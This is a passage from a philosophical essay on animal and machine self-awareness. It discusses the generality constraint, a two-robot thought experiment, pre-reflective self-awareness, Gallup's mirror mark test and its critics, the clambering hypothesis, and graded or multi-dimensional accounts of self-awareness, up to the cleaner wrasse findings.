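The objection also needs a way to tell when an agent represents itself. De Sá Pereira uses the generality constraint, which the British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed in 1982 as a condition on having concepts. To have the concept of being heavy, a thinker must be able to apply it in thought to each thing she has a concept of. To have a concept of a particular thing, she must be able to think of it as having any property she has a concept of. Someone who can think "Ann is heavy" and "Ben is hungry" must also be able to think "Ann is hungry" and "Ben is heavy".

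The constraint gives a practical test for self-awareness, which is whether an agent can ascribe the same property to itself and to something else. An ape passes if it can judge whether a branch will hold it and also whether the branch will hold another ape. A forward model that only makes accurate predictions about the ape's own movements does not pass, because it cannot apply what it has learned about the ape's weight to the other ape.

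De Sá Pereira uses the constraint to defend an old view that self-consciousness requires a concept of oneself. In his version, an animal can have this concept without having language or thinking about its own thoughts. He criticises Bermúdez for linking concepts so closely to language that anything a creature without language represents automatically counts as nonconceptual. On de Sá Pereira's account, an infant already has a self-concept if it can think "I am in pain" and can also think of the same "I" as hungry or sleepy.

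De Sá Pereira then presents a dilemma for anyone who believes in self-consciousness without concepts. Suppose a prey animal runs from a predator. If its behaviour is good evidence that it thinks "a predator is coming towards me", it is equally good evidence that it thinks "I am in danger" and "I must climb the nearest tree". The animal can then combine its representation of itself with other properties, so it has a self-concept. If the behaviour isn't good enough evidence, the simpler explanation is that the animal represents the predator approaching and doesn't represent itself at all. He thinks it is an empirical question which of these is true of a given animal, but he sees no compelling reason to believe in anything between them.

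The philosopher Christopher Peacocke does think there is something between them. He suggests that a creature might keep a "file" on itself, in which it automatically combines the information that there is a pond to its left and that it is running straight ahead. De Sá Pereira answers that if the animal also knows it is thirsty and runs to the pond to drink, it is more natural to say it is reasoning about itself. That seems too quick, because an animal might combine thirst with the direction of water in a single fixed routine and be unable to use either in any other way. The dilemma is strongest for animals that behave flexibly in many situations, and it has the least force when the only evidence is that an animal ran away.

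### Two controllers and a gap

The difference is easier to see in a machine whose workings we know. Imagine two robots, each 60 centimetres wide, driving between shelves. Both go through 70-centimetre gaps and turn away from 50-centimetre ones, with equal speed and accuracy.

The first robot's controller maps sensations and commands to new sensations. From many attempts, it has learned that if the edges of a gap look a certain way in the camera and the robot drives forward, the touch sensors on the robot's sides will fire. It therefore avoids commands that it predicts will lead to touch. The mapping depends on the robot's width, since the controller of a wider robot would have learned a different one, but nothing in the controller represents that width or the robot itself.

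The second robot's controller keeps a list of objects and their widths. The robot is on the list at 60 centimetres, and so is a crate at 80. To decide whether something will fit through a gap, the controller compares two numbers:

x fits through the gap if width(x) < width(gap)

When x is the robot itself, the controller uses the answer to steer.

No test with ordinary gaps will separate the two robots. Planning may not separate them either, because the first controller could run its model offline, predict a touch for each of several routes and choose the route without one. They differ when someone asks them to do something new without further training:

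- **Judging another object.** Asked whether the crate will fit through the 70-centimetre gap, the second controller puts 80 in place of 60 and answers no. The first controller predicts only what its own sensors will register, so it has no way to answer.
- **Using the width for another purpose.** The second controller can work out whether its robot would block a narrow aisle for others, by using the number it already has. The first would have to learn this separately, since its own touch sensors register nothing when another robot gets stuck behind it.
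- **Carrying a wide load.** If someone straps a 90-centimetre board across each robot and the second controller can measure the board, it changes one number and stops trying to enter the 70-centimetre gap. The first has to correct its predictions from collisions. If neither can detect the board beforehand, both will crash.

The wide load is the least reliable of these tests. If an engineer gave the first controller an adjustable width setting, it would adjust to the board as quickly as the second. But it couldn't answer the question about the crate, because the setting affects only its own predicted sensations. Like the Z-landers, who can report rain but not where it is raining, this controller can represent a width without representing what has that width. Adjusting to a change in one's own body is therefore weaker evidence of self-representation than applying the same reasoning to another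 body. Experiments on what animals know about their own size face the same difficulty.

Perry's supermarket story shows that even the second controller needs more than a list. Suppose the list came from a warehouse inventory and gives the width of "unit 7" as 60 centimetres. If nothing links unit 7 to the robot being steered, the controller is in the same position as Perry before he looked in his cart. It can calculate that unit 7 will fit through the gap, but it can't use that result to decide whether to drive forward. To represent the robot in the first person, the controller has to use that entry when it steers and update it from the robot's own sensors.

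The example also exposes a weakness in the generality constraint. If width is the only property the second controller can represent, it passes because it can apply that property to everything on its list, including itself. Yet few people would call it self-aware. The constraint tests whether an agent can freely combine its representations, and an agent with very few of them can do so. Passing is much more significant for an ape that can think about weight, hunger, rank and danger than for a robot that can represent only width.

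### Explaining behaviour without concepts

Bermúdez holds that we should attribute thoughts to a creature if they best explain its behaviour in a way that reflects how the creature itself understands the world. A defender of his view can use Perry's supermarket example against the objection. Perry's behaviour made no sense until he thought of the messy shopper as himself. A prey animal's flight seems to need the same kind of explanation, because the thought that a predator is approaching some animal or other would give it no reason to run. Since the prey has no language, and perhaps no concepts, its first-person thought must be simpler than Perry's.

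De Sá Pereira accepts Bermúdez's principle and draws the opposite conclusion. If the prey only ever sees approaching predators from its own position, and always runs when it sees one, the thought "predator coming" is enough to explain its flight. Adding "towards me" explains nothing more, just as adding "in Z-land" to "it's raining" would not help explain why a Z-lander takes an umbrella.

Self-representation would help explain the animal's behavior if the animal responded differently to threats to itself and threats to others. Suppose a bird flies away when a hawk dives at it but gives an alarm call when the hawk dives at its chick. Representing only "predator coming" wouldn't explain this, because the bird has to distinguish between the possible targets. Even then, a separate response to each visual pattern might be enough, since a hawk diving at the bird looks different from one diving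 at the chick. Bermúdez's argument becomes stronger as the animal uses the distinction in more ways. But in those cases the generality constraint also suggests that the animal has a self-concept, so they don't clearly support self-consciousness without concepts.

### Awareness in which the self is not an object

Philosophers in the phenomenological tradition, which studies experience from the first-person point of view, reject Musholt and de Sá Pereira's assumption that to be self-aware is to represent oneself. They say there is also pre-reflective self-awareness, in which the self is the subject of an experience and not its object. *The bodily self* (Legrand, 2006) reports Dan Zahavi's view that a person is aware of each of her experiences as hers without being one more thing that she is conscious of. If so, perception may still involve self-awareness even though it doesn't represent the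 self.

Rowlands (2016), in *Are animals persons?*, connects this idea directly to predicting the effects of movement. Someone who looks at a book on a table sees only the front cover, yet she sees a book and not a flat façade. Rowlands explains this by her implicit expectations about how its appearance would change if she moved to the left or the right, or if the book turned. She is involved in all these expectations, since they concern what would happen if she moved, but the object of her awareness is the book. Similarly, when she sees that a chair is suitable for sitting on, she is aware of her body as something she perceives with. When she recognises herself in a mirror, by contrast, her body is something she looks at. Rowlands therefore thinks that the mirror test detects only reflective self-awareness, in which one's own body or mind is the object of a thought. (He also uses the distinction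 to argue that many animals are persons.)

Rowlands also gives a formal criterion for pre-reflective self-awareness, which he illustrates with a dog that meets another dog and thinks "this is familiar". That thought is not about the first dog itself. But if the first dog could also think about its own mental states, having the thought would guarantee that it was at least disposed to think "I have seen this dog before". Any mental act with this property meets Rowlands's criterion.

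Taken by itself, this criterion might also cover the first robot. If its controller could think about itself, a predicted touch on the left would presumably lead it to think "I am about to hit something". But this only describes what the controller would think if it had an ability it lacks. Likewise, a Z-lander would think "It is raining in Z-land" instead of "It is raining" if he had the concept of Z-land, but it doesn't follow that he is already aware of Z-land. The criterion is plausible for the dog because the dog is already experiencing something. Rowlands relies on this too, because he describes pre-reflective self-awareness as built into conscious experience.

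Legrand comes closer to defending the comparator itself. She argues that people are pre-reflectively aware of their bodies when they experience their actions and perceptions as fitting together, and she names von Holst's comparison of commands with sensory feedback as the mechanism behind this. But she does not equate self-awareness with prediction, and she thinks neither intention nor proprioception is enough on its own. She also puts more weight on matching commands with actual sensations than with predicted ones.

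Legrand agrees with Musholt that having information about oneself is different from perceiving oneself as oneself. The nerves from a person's limbs lead only to that person's brain, so the information they carry is always about that person's body. Legrand argues that this cannot explain why the body feels like one's own, because people have no access to how their nerves are arranged. But the same objection seems to apply to the comparator, since people have no access to its workings. Legrand says that matching intention, action and sensation makes the information meaningful "from within". That would answer the objection if the person experiences the result of the match, but then the comparator explains the person's self-awareness only if the person is already conscious.

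Legrand discusses a patient known as RS, who could not feel touches on her right hand after damage to the left side of her brain. To her surprise, she could still point to where someone had touched it. The researchers compared this to blindsight, in which people respond correctly to things they report not seeing. Legrand takes the case as evidence that RS had lost awareness of her hand as an object but kept awareness of her body as a subject. RS's surprise suggests another interpretation, that accurate information about her body guided her pointing without any awareness of the touch. If information can guide a conscious person in this way, a forward model's success in guiding an agent doesn't show that the agent has pre-reflective self-awareness.

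Pre-reflective self-awareness is therefore a good reply to the claim that only an agent with a self-concept can be self-aware, but it doesn't show that a forward model alone is enough for self-awareness. In an animal that has experiences, a forward model might explain why the animal perceives a stable world from a position that changes as it moves, and a phenomenologist could reasonably call that self-awareness. The same model would make the same predictions in a robot without experiences, but the robot's states would not belong to any subject.

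## The view that self-awareness begins with mirror self-recognition

Musholt and de Sá Pereira hold that a self-aware agent must represent itself. Gallup believes that his mark test can show whether an animal does. In *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977), he distinguishes having an experience from being aware of having it. People can turn their attention outwards to the world or inwards to themselves, and he identifies self-awareness with the ability to turn it inwards or, in the phrase he uses most often, to become the object of one's own attention. This definition excludes pre-reflective self-awareness.

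### Four chimpanzees and a mirror

Most animals treat their reflection as another animal. Gallup wondered whether they only lacked practice with mirrors, since people grow up surrounded by them. According to *Simian Selves* (Shmuely, 2026), Gallup chose four wild-born chimpanzees for his 1970 experiment and kept each alone in a small cage for two days, then put a mirror in front of it for ten days.

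At first the chimpanzees bobbed, vocalised and threatened, as they would with a stranger. After two or three days they began to use the mirror to look at themselves. They groomed parts of their bodies that they couldn't see directly, picked food from between their teeth, blew bubbles and made faces. As they did more of this, they spent less time looking at the mirror.

This behaviour convinced Gallup, but he expected other researchers to doubt his interpretation, so he devised the mark test. After the tenth day he anaesthetised each chimpanzee, took the mirror away, and painted the top of one eyebrow ridge and the top half of the opposite ear with a bright red dye. He had tried the dye on his own skin to make sure he couldn't feel or smell it. Once they had recovered, the chimpanzees touched the marked areas more than 25 times as often with the mirror as without it. Some also looked at or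 sniffed the fingers they had used, although the dye had dried.

Gallup also marked some chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. They ignored the dye and reacted to the reflection as if it were another chimpanzee, which suggests that the first group had learned during the ten days that the reflection was their own.

Macaques behaved very differently. Gallup tested three species, some for as long as 21 days, and saw no monkey use the mirror to inspect itself or its marks. He later gave a single crab-eating macaque more than 2,400 hours with a mirror over five months, with the same result. Monkeys can understand mirrors in other ways. When they see food in a mirror, they can learn to turn round and reach for the real food. They also notice marks. Gallup, Anderson and Shillito report in *The Mirror Test* that animals that ignore a mark on the face will touch one on the wrist or belly, where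 they can see it directly.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed that the anaesthetic explained the chimpanzees' behaviour. Chimpanzees often touch their faces, and if they were still drowsy during the first count, they would do so less then and more later, whether or not there was a mirror. Gallup and his co-authors reply that most researchers wait until the anaesthetic has worn off, sometimes for more than a day, and that chimpanzees have also passed after being marked without it. Heyes's explanation also does not fit two results from a 1997 experiment by Daniel Povinelli and colleagues. The chimpanzees touched the marked brow and ear far more than the unmarked ones, and they were most interested in the marks just after the mirror appeared, whereas animals recovering from an anaesthetic should touch their faces more as time passes.

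### The verdict after fifty years

Other laboratories have repeated Gallup's result, though many chimpanzees fail the test. *Mirror self-recognition* (Anderson and Gallup, 2015) describes a study of 92 captive chimpanzees in which only one of the 46 animals aged 2 to 6 recognised itself. Signs of self-recognition were most common between the ages of 8 and 15. The ability seems fairly stable. When researchers retested 12 chimpanzees after eight years, 67 percent reacted as they had before. Orangutans also pass the mark test. Bonobos use mirrors to inspect themselves, but the early studies did not include a mark test. The evidence for gorillas is mixed.

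In 2020, Gallup and the primatologist James Anderson reviewed the claims made for other species. They accepted the evidence for chimpanzees and, to a lesser degree, orangutans, but for no other animal apart from humans. Since 1970, researchers had also reported self-recognition in elephants, dolphins, magpies and a small fish. Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, summarise the three criteria that Gallup and Anderson applied:

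1. Several studies, ideally from different laboratories, must give positive results.
2. A reasonable number of individuals must pass.
3. Further experiments must exclude other explanations.

Moving the mirror is one such experiment. Two rhesus macaques that had stopped threatening their reflections started again when an experimenter moved the mirror to another side of the cage. They had apparently become used to seeing a monkey in one place. Experimenters should also check that an animal doesn't investigate its own mark the first time it sees a mirror, or when it sees a similar mark on another animal.

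These are sensible criteria, but the evidence for chimpanzees is weaker on some of them than the verdict suggests. Kohda and his colleagues, who are defending their own claim about the fish, count 97 tested chimpanzees, of which only about 40 percent passed. They also note that Gallup's 1970 study had only two control chimpanzees, which he observed for 30 minutes. Researchers widely accept that some chimpanzees recognise themselves, but the low pass rate makes it risky to conclude much from a failure. Few people would say that the chimpanzees that failed lack a self-concept that the others have.

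### From recognition to a self-concept

Gallup's 1970 paper called the result "the first experimental demonstration of a self-concept in a subhuman form", in words quoted by Nautilus' *What Do Animals See in a Mirror*. His argument for this conclusion has two premises:

1. An animal that uses its reflection to investigate its own face has worked out that the reflection shows itself.
2. An animal cannot work out that an image shows itself unless it already has a concept of itself.

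On Gallup's account, the chimpanzees therefore had a self-concept before they saw a mirror, and the mirror only showed them what they looked like to others.

On this view, an agent that only predicts the consequences of its own actions is not self-aware. Gallup accepts that many animals may be conscious of their own bodies through touch, sight and proprioception. But he argues that without a sense of identity, being aware of one's body may be no different from being aware of any other object. Macaques seem to support him. Their brains allow for the effects of their own movements, which include the movements of their reflections. Yet after five months, one macaque had shown no convincing sign of recognising itself. Predicting the effects of one's own actions is therefore not enough to pass the mark test. Whether it is enough for self-awareness depends on whether Gallup is right about what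 the test detects.

The second premise is somewhat plausible. Perry had to connect the man in the supermarket mirror with himself before he would stop. A chimpanzee that sees a red mark on its reflection and raises a hand to its own brow has made a similar connection. Chimpanzees also groom one another's faces, so the chimpanzee at the mirror may be treating its own face as the same kind of thing as other chimpanzees' faces. By de Sá Pereira's test, that would be some evidence of a self-concept.

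However, the premise supports a much more limited self-concept than Gallup has in mind. He defines identity as a sense of continuity over time and space. To find the mark, a chimpanzee needs some representation of its current body, but it doesn't need to think of itself as having existed yesterday. The psychologist Thomas Suddendorf, quoted by Nautilus, suggests that an animal could recognise itself by comparing the image it sees with how it expects to look. Such an animal would have a model of its own appearance but would not need to introspect. Others think it might be enough for an animal to match the movements it feels to those it sees.

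Gallup tried to test whether chimpanzees have a self-concept before they ever see a mirror. The sociologists Charles Cooley and George Herbert Mead had argued that people come to think about themselves by learning how others see them. If that is also true of chimpanzees, those reared alone should fail the mark test. Gallup and his colleagues gave wild-born and isolation-reared chimpanzees nine days with a mirror and marked them on the tenth. The wild-born animals touched their marks 13.5 times as often as the isolated ones. The isolated animals touched theirs no more often than the wild-born animals had without a mirror. In a second study, none of three isolation-reared chimpanzees recognised itself at first. After two of them had lived together for three months, both showed preliminary signs of self-recognition. The third, which had stayed alone, showed none.

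These results fit Gallup's account, but he admits there are simpler explanations. A chimpanzee that has never met another might not notice anything odd about a stranger that copies its every move. Isolation may also have damaged the animals' ability to learn. The second study was also small, comparing two animals with one.

Gallup and his colleagues later added evidence from the human brain. People with damage to the frontal cortex may have trouble recognising their own faces, and do worse at evaluating themselves and remembering their own past. In another study, doctors anaesthetised one half of epileptic patients' brains at a time and showed each patient a blend of their own face and a famous one. Patients who saw the picture with only the right half awake later remembered their own face, while those who saw it with only the left half awake remembered the famous one. This suggests that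 the right half of the brain has a special role in recognising one's own face. But the patients all had a self-concept already, so the study doesn't show whether a chimpanzee needs one to pass the mark test.

Gallup's conclusion about monkeys has a separate problem. Even if every animal that passes the mirror test has a self-concept, an animal that fails may also have one but lack something else the test requires. Gallup allowed for this in 1977, when he suggested that animals might have different degrees of self-awareness, that the threshold for recognising oneself in a mirror might be high, and that monkeys might yet pass easier tests. The view he and his colleagues later defended is less cautious and harder to reconcile with the idea that self-awareness comes in degrees.

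### From self-awareness to other minds

Gallup later argued that passing the mark test is evidence of much more than a self-concept. In their 2025 review, Kohda and colleagues list three components Gallup attributed to self-awareness. The first is a sense of continuity, which lets an animal think of itself in the past and the future. The second is a sense of agency, an awareness of its own actions, knowledge and intentions. The third is a sense of identity, which lets it be aware of its own existence and reflect on death.

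He also thought that self-aware animals can work out what others think and feel. Gallup and colleagues give the example of a woman who holds a door open for someone carrying a large box. She knows from experience what it is like to want to go through a door with her hands full, so she can infer what the other person wants. An animal that can't think about its own mental states has no such experience to draw on. Gallup and colleagues therefore predict that species that fail the mirror test will not intentionally deceive others, sympathise with them or hold grudges.

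Their evidence comes mainly from children. Most children pass the mark test by age two, and they show signs of understanding what other people see or feel only after they begin to recognise themselves. In one study of children aged 18 to 24 months, those who recognised themselves were more likely to help or comfort their mothers when the mothers pretended to be upset. In another, pairs of children who recognised themselves imitated each other for longer. But many abilities appear during the second year, and one can appear after another without depending on it. Gallup and his colleagues concede, when discussing a different ability, that researchers can rarely rule out age as the explanation in such studies.

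They also cite autistic children, who often have difficulty inferring what other people are thinking. Self-recognition tends to develop late in these children, and may never appear in as many as 30 percent of them. But at least 70 percent do come to recognise themselves, and if many of these still find it hard to infer what others think, self-recognition doesn't guarantee that ability. Gallup could reply that self-awareness only makes the ability possible. That would fit the evidence, but then passing the mark test would not show that an animal understands other minds.

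Suddendorf and Corballis, in *Mental Time Travel and the Evolution of the Human Mind*, argue that only humans can mentally relive past events and imagine future ones, and that self-awareness is just one of several abilities this requires. If they are right, a chimpanzee can recognise itself in a mirror without being able to think of itself at other times. Kohda and colleagues also suggest that self-awareness may be needed for these more advanced abilities. Finding one of them in an animal would then be evidence of self-awareness, but self-awareness would not be evidence that the animal has any of them.

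### Heavy apes on bending branches

Gallup's account also leaves it unclear why self-awareness should have evolved in great apes and not in monkeys. According to Discover's *The Tarzan Syndrome*, most researchers of the time explained the evolution of primate intelligence by the demands of social life. Many monkeys live in complex groups too, however. Povinelli and Cant (1995), in *Arboreal Clambering and the Evolution of Self-Conception*, looked instead at how apes move through trees, and especially at orangutans. Their explanation, known as the clambering hypothesis, runs roughly as follows:

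1. A small monkey can run and leap along branches that hardly bend under it, so it can get by with a few fixed patterns of movement.
2. As the ancestors of the great apes became heavier, branches bent or broke under them, and fixed patterns became dangerous.
3. A heavy ape therefore has to clamber, which means using its arms and legs in irregular combinations and spreading its weight over several supports.
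4. To clamber safely, it has to work out in advance how its own weight will change those supports.
5. An ape that does this represents its own body as a cause of what happens around it, and so has a limited concept of itself.

Suppose an orangutan is sitting near the trunk of a tree and sees a branch of the next tree level with her shoulders. As she climbs out towards it, the branch under her sags, so the other branch may be out of reach by the time she gets there. To choose a safe route, she has to predict where both branches will be after she has moved.

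On this hypothesis, self-awareness still has a threshold that only great apes and humans have crossed, but they crossed it by predicting the effects of their own actions. This prediction is much more demanding than the fly's, because the ape must run an offline model that includes its own weight as a cause. Povinelli and Cant also claim less than Gallup does, since they write only of the ability to conceive of "limited aspects of the self". An ape could understand what its weight does to a branch without understanding that it has thoughts.

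Later fieldwork supports the claim that orangutans deal with flexible branches in unusual ways. Susannah Thorpe and colleagues reported in 2007 that wild orangutans in Sumatra cross some gaps by rocking a slender tree until they can reach the next one. They calculated that this takes less than half the energy of jumping. In 2009 they reported that on the most flexible supports, orangutans hold on to several supports for a long time and move their limbs in an irregular order that helps to keep the swaying from building up. These findings fit the second and third steps of the argument. They are weaker evidence for the fourth, because an orangutan could rock a tree by responding to how the movement feels, much as a child learns to pump a swing.

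The fifth step is the most doubtful. Like the first of the two robots described earlier, an orangutan might predict how far each branch will sag under her without representing her own weight. There would be better evidence that she represents it if she could also judge which branches will hold a lighter youngster. De Waal (2019), in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, challenges the threshold by pointing out that a monkey also needs to know whether a branch will carry its weight before landing on it. Povinelli and Cant can answer that a monkey might simply have learned to avoid thin branches, but a similar explanation might then work for at least some of what orangutans do.

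Gorillas are another difficulty. Povinelli suggested that their ancestors could recognise themselves and that gorillas lost the ability during evolution, though it may reappear in gorillas raised in unusual conditions. The clambering hypothesis could explain the loss, since gorillas spend most of their time on the ground, but chimpanzees also travel mostly on the ground and have kept the ability.

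## The view that self-awareness comes in degrees or kinds

If monkeys also have to judge whether a branch will hold them, monkeys and apes may differ in how self-aware they are, not in whether they are self-aware at all. This seems to offer a compromise about action prediction: an agent that predicts the consequences of its own actions is self-aware, but only slightly. Whether the compromise works depends on what "comes in degrees" means. It could mean any of three things:

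1. Self-awareness is a single capacity, and some agents have more of it than others, as some people have sharper eyesight than others.
2. Self-awareness is a stack of capacities, each of which needs the ones below it, as long division needs subtraction.
3. Self-awareness is a group of capacities that can vary independently, as a fast runner may be a poor swimmer.

Suppose the fly in the striped cylinder can predict the visual effects of its turns but has no other ability of this sort. If self-awareness is a single capacity that comes in degrees, the fly has a little of it and a chimpanzee has a lot. If self-awareness is a stack of capacities, each depending on the ones below, the fly has the bottom layer. But that layer may not be self-awareness at all, just as knowing how to subtract, which long division requires, doesn't amount to knowing a little long division. If the capacities are independent,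 the fly may have one kind of self-awareness but none of the others, and may be no closer to having them than an animal with no self-awareness.

### A scale with no zero

De Waal calls Gallup's view a "Big Bang" theory because it implies that self-awareness appeared suddenly in a handful of species. He argues that complex mental abilities evolve in small steps from simpler ones that many species share, so related species should not differ in an all-or-nothing way. In his model, humans and great apes have the most self-awareness, and other animals have less but still some, because he thinks every animal needs a self-concept. For example, before a monkey challenges a rival, it has to know whether it is strong enough to win.

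He also objects to grouping together all the animals that fail the mark test. Robins repeatedly attack their reflection in a window, while cats and dogs soon learn to ignore theirs. African grey parrots, like monkeys, can use a mirror to find objects that are out of sight. In one experiment, brown capuchin monkeys faced either a mirror, a monkey they knew or a stranger. Females made about 38 times as much eye contact with their reflection as with a stranger, and males about 11 times as much. They did so from the first time they saw the mirror, so they had probably not learned the difference during the experiment.

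These findings show that sorting animals into those that pass and those that fail is too crude, but they don't show that the animals have different amounts of one capacity. A reflection moves exactly when the capuchin moves, so a capuchin that predicts the effects of its own movements might notice that the reflection doesn't behave like another monkey without realising that it is looking at itself. Capuchins' reactions to mirrors might then fall between those of robins and chimpanzees because the three animals have different abilities.

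The argument from evolution also has a gap, because an ability can evolve in small steps without every relative having a little of it. Birds' wings evolved gradually from the forelimbs of animals that couldn't fly, but crocodiles, the closest living relatives of birds, cannot fly at all. And a monkey may avoid stronger rivals because it has learned which fights end badly. That would be useful information about itself, but it would not be a self-concept by de Sá Pereira's test.

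Browning and Veit (2025), in *Self-Awareness and Personhood in Non-Human Animals*, also call self-awareness a gradient. They connect its most basic bodily form with an animal's ability to recognise which sensations its own actions have caused. They are less sure that every animal has it, and particularly doubt that animals that stay in one place and live rather like plants, such as sea anemones, do.

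### Layers in a child's development

The best-known account of self-awareness as a series of levels comes from research on children. *Five levels of self-awareness as they unfold early in life* (Rochat, 2003) describes five levels that children reach in order, after a level 0 with no self-awareness.

| Level | What the child can do | Approximate age |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Differentiation | Distinguish its own movements and touch from other events | From birth |
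| 2. Situation | Relate its body to the things around it, and explore the effects of its actions | From 2 months |
| 3. Identification | Recognise the image in a mirror as "me" | From 18 months |
| 4. Permanence | Recognise itself in pictures and films from the past | From 3 years |
| 5. Self-consciousness | Consider how other people see it | By 4 to 5 years |

Action prediction belongs at level 1 and partly at level 2. Rochat compares the levels to the layers of an onion because children keep the earlier levels as they add new ones.

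Rochat and de Waal seem to disagree about whether any animal is at level 0, since Rochat gives dogs, cats and monkeys in front of mirrors as examples of it. But Rochat uses different evidence for animals and for infants. He credits newborns with level 1 because they respond differently to their own touch and to someone else's. By that standard a dog would probably reach level 1 too, and so might a crawling worm. Applying the same test to animals and infants removes much of the disagreement.

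A fixed order in childhood doesn't prove that later levels need earlier ones. Most babies get teeth before they can walk, but walking doesn't depend on teeth. It would be better evidence if some children had the lower ability without the higher one, and none had the higher without the lower. Work by Povinelli and colleagues, which Rochat describes, provides the first half of this evidence for levels 3 and 4. Children aged three and under tended to reach for a large sticker on their head when they saw it on live video, but not when they saw the same video replayed three minutes later. One three-year-old watching herself on television said that it was Jennifer and that there was a sticker, then asked why Jennifer was wearing her shirt.

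The connection between levels 1 and 3 is less certain. Adults recognise themselves in photographs, which contain no movement to predict. They may still have needed to watch their own movements in a mirror to learn what they look like. In that case, people would need action prediction to learn to recognise themselves, but not to do so afterwards.

The five levels may also divide into two kinds. Legrain (2011) assigns the two lowest levels to an implicit "I" and the upper three to an explicit "me", an idea of the self to which a person can turn her attention. On this reading, Musholt could accept all five levels and still hold that self-representation begins at level 3.

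Rochat adds that adults constantly move between the levels. A tennis player mid-rally is at level 1 or 2, and her game usually gets worse if she starts to think about the shape of her backhand. "More self-aware" can therefore describe how much someone is using a capacity at a given moment. The psychologist Alain Morin writes in his review *Self-Awareness Part 1* that most psychological experiments on adults measure self-awareness in this sense. Mirrors increase it. In one study he cites, children told to take only one sweet at Halloween broke the rule less often in front of a mirror. The mirror prompted the children to use a capacity they already had, so such results are little evidence of whether a fly has the same capacity to a lower degree.

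### Kinds that can come apart

DeGrazia rejects the assumption that self-awareness is a single phenomenon. In addition to bodily agential self-awareness, he describes three other types:

- Social self-awareness is awareness of one's position in relationships, as when a monkey knows that another monkey outranks it but is also its ally.
- Introspective awareness is awareness of one's own mental states, such as being angry or unsure.
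- Narrative identity is awareness of one's life as something like a story, with memories, relationships, values and plans.

An agent that only predicts its own actions has at most part of the bodily type.

Some evidence suggests that an animal can have one of these types without another. Dogs form dominance hierarchies and alliances, which DeGrazia takes as signs of social self-awareness, but they lose interest in mirrors. Orangutans recognise themselves in mirrors but live mostly alone, and he is not sure that they form enduring relationships as other great apes do.

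Macaques may be able to monitor their own uncertainty even though they fail the mark test. Researchers trained monkeys to use a joystick to answer questions about visual patterns on a screen. A correct answer earned a food pellet and a wrong one caused a delay. The monkeys could also skip a question, which brought neither food nor delay, and they did so more often when the patterns were hard to tell apart. Monkeys that had learned to skip questions in one perceptual task could immediately do so in other perceptual tasks and in memory tasks. DeGrazia concludes that they knew when they were unsure. Browning and Veit note that simpler explanations may account for such data, but also that macaques have done well in all the more demanding tests researchers have tried. Rats passed an early test of this kind but failed a later one.

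If macaques are aware of their own uncertainty but cannot recognise themselves in mirrors, then introspection does not require mirror self-recognition. That would be evidence against any hierarchy that places self-recognition below introspection. But both conclusions about macaques are uncertain, and even DeGrazia does not treat the types of self-awareness as fully independent. He thinks a creature that is aware of itself as a distinct being with feelings will ordinarily be aware of having those feelings, so bodily self-awareness usually brings some introspection with it.

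Morin divides self-awareness differently, by what a person attends to. Body, appearance and behaviour are public aspects of the self, because other people can see them. Emotions and goals are private aspects. Meta-self-awareness is the awareness that one is self-aware. In experiments, small mirrors make people attend more to private aspects, while large mirrors and audiences draw attention to public ones. But Morin, like Gallup, defines self-awareness as the capacity to become the object of one's own attention. He calls an animal that merely processes information from its surroundings and responds well to it "conscious" but not self-aware.

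The philosopher Jonathan Birch and two comparative psychologists combine a stack with independent capacities. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, argue that animals' conscious experience varies along five dimensions. The others are the richness of perception, the richness of feelings such as pleasure and pain, how unified experience is at one time, and how connected it is across time. The fifth is selfhood, an animal's conscious awareness of itself as distinct from the world outside, which has three grades:

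1. The animal registers some experiences as representing events in its own body and others as representing events in the world.
2. It is aware of its body as a persisting object in the world, which it plausibly needs to pass the mark test.
3. It is aware of itself as the persisting subject of a stream of experiences, distinct from other such subjects.

Birch and colleagues connect the lowest grade of self-awareness with active animals' need to distinguish sensory changes they cause themselves from those with outside causes. But even this grade concerns experiences, and Browning and Veit likewise define self-awareness as a subject's experience of a self. On these views, as on the earlier proposal to count only sentient creatures, prediction alone is not enough for self-awareness.

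If self-awareness has several independent components, it may be impossible to say which of two animals is more self-aware. Birch and colleagues discuss a similar problem with vision, whose richness depends on several things, including how much an animal sees at once and how finely it can discriminate. If one species does better on every component, its visual experience is richer overall. If each does better on some, separate comparisons may be more useful. The same rule works for self-awareness. Suppose that three imaginary animals have these scores for bodily, social and introspective self-awareness:

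A = (3, 1, 2)

B = (2, 1, 1)

C = (1, 3, 0)

A is more self-aware than B, because it scores at least as high on every component and higher on two. A and C cannot be ranked this way. Adding up the scores puts A ahead by 6 to 4, but counting social self-awareness four times puts C ahead by 13 to 9, and nothing about the animals determines the correct weights. An agent that only predicts its own actions might score (1, 0, 0), which is below all three. So even if the components are independent, such an agent can still be called less self-aware than a chimpanzee, provided that its score of 1 counts as self-awareness at all.

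### Why a small fish should outrank a monkey

Kohda and colleagues object that no one can explain how mirror tests rank species. Brain size once seemed a rough guide, since great apes, dolphins and elephants passed, but it was hard to explain why magpies passed while ravens and parrots failed. Then the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish, passed the mark test and seemed to recognise itself in photographs. According to Kohda and colleagues, neither brain size nor way of life explains why this fish would have evolved a higher level of self-awareness than most mammals and birds.

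They propose instead that the wrasse inherited self-awareness based on a mental image of oneself from the last common ancestor of modern bony fish and land vertebrates, which was itself a fish. On this shared-ancestry hypothesis, many species fail the mark test because it is badly suited to them. Gorillas, for example, avoid looking one another in the face, and the one that passed, Koko, had grown up among humans. Wrasses that scraped at a brown mark resembling a parasite ignored blue and green ones. Many animals can also recognise other individuals by their faces, including several small fish and even a paper wasp. An animal that can store an image of another's face might be able to store one of its own.

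The hypothesis is weaker if most of these failures are genuine rather than false negatives, because many separate lineages must then have lost an ability that their common ancestor had. It might be simpler to suppose that the ability evolved several times. One experiment suggests that at least some failures are genuine. Experimenters took marmosets that could use a mirror to find hidden food and marked them with chocolate cream, which marmosets love. The marmosets tried to eat the cream off the mirror. Kohda and colleagues accept that this probably means the marmosets didn't recognise their own faces, though they find it puzzling that a marmoset would try to eat from a stranger's head.

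A gradualist can answer the objection by denying that the fish ranks so high, as de Waal does, putting it at about the level of monkeys. A gradualist could also give up the single scale and say that the wrasse has a good image of its own face and little else. Similarly, Kohda and colleagues don't think their results show that the fish can imagine its future or understand other minds.

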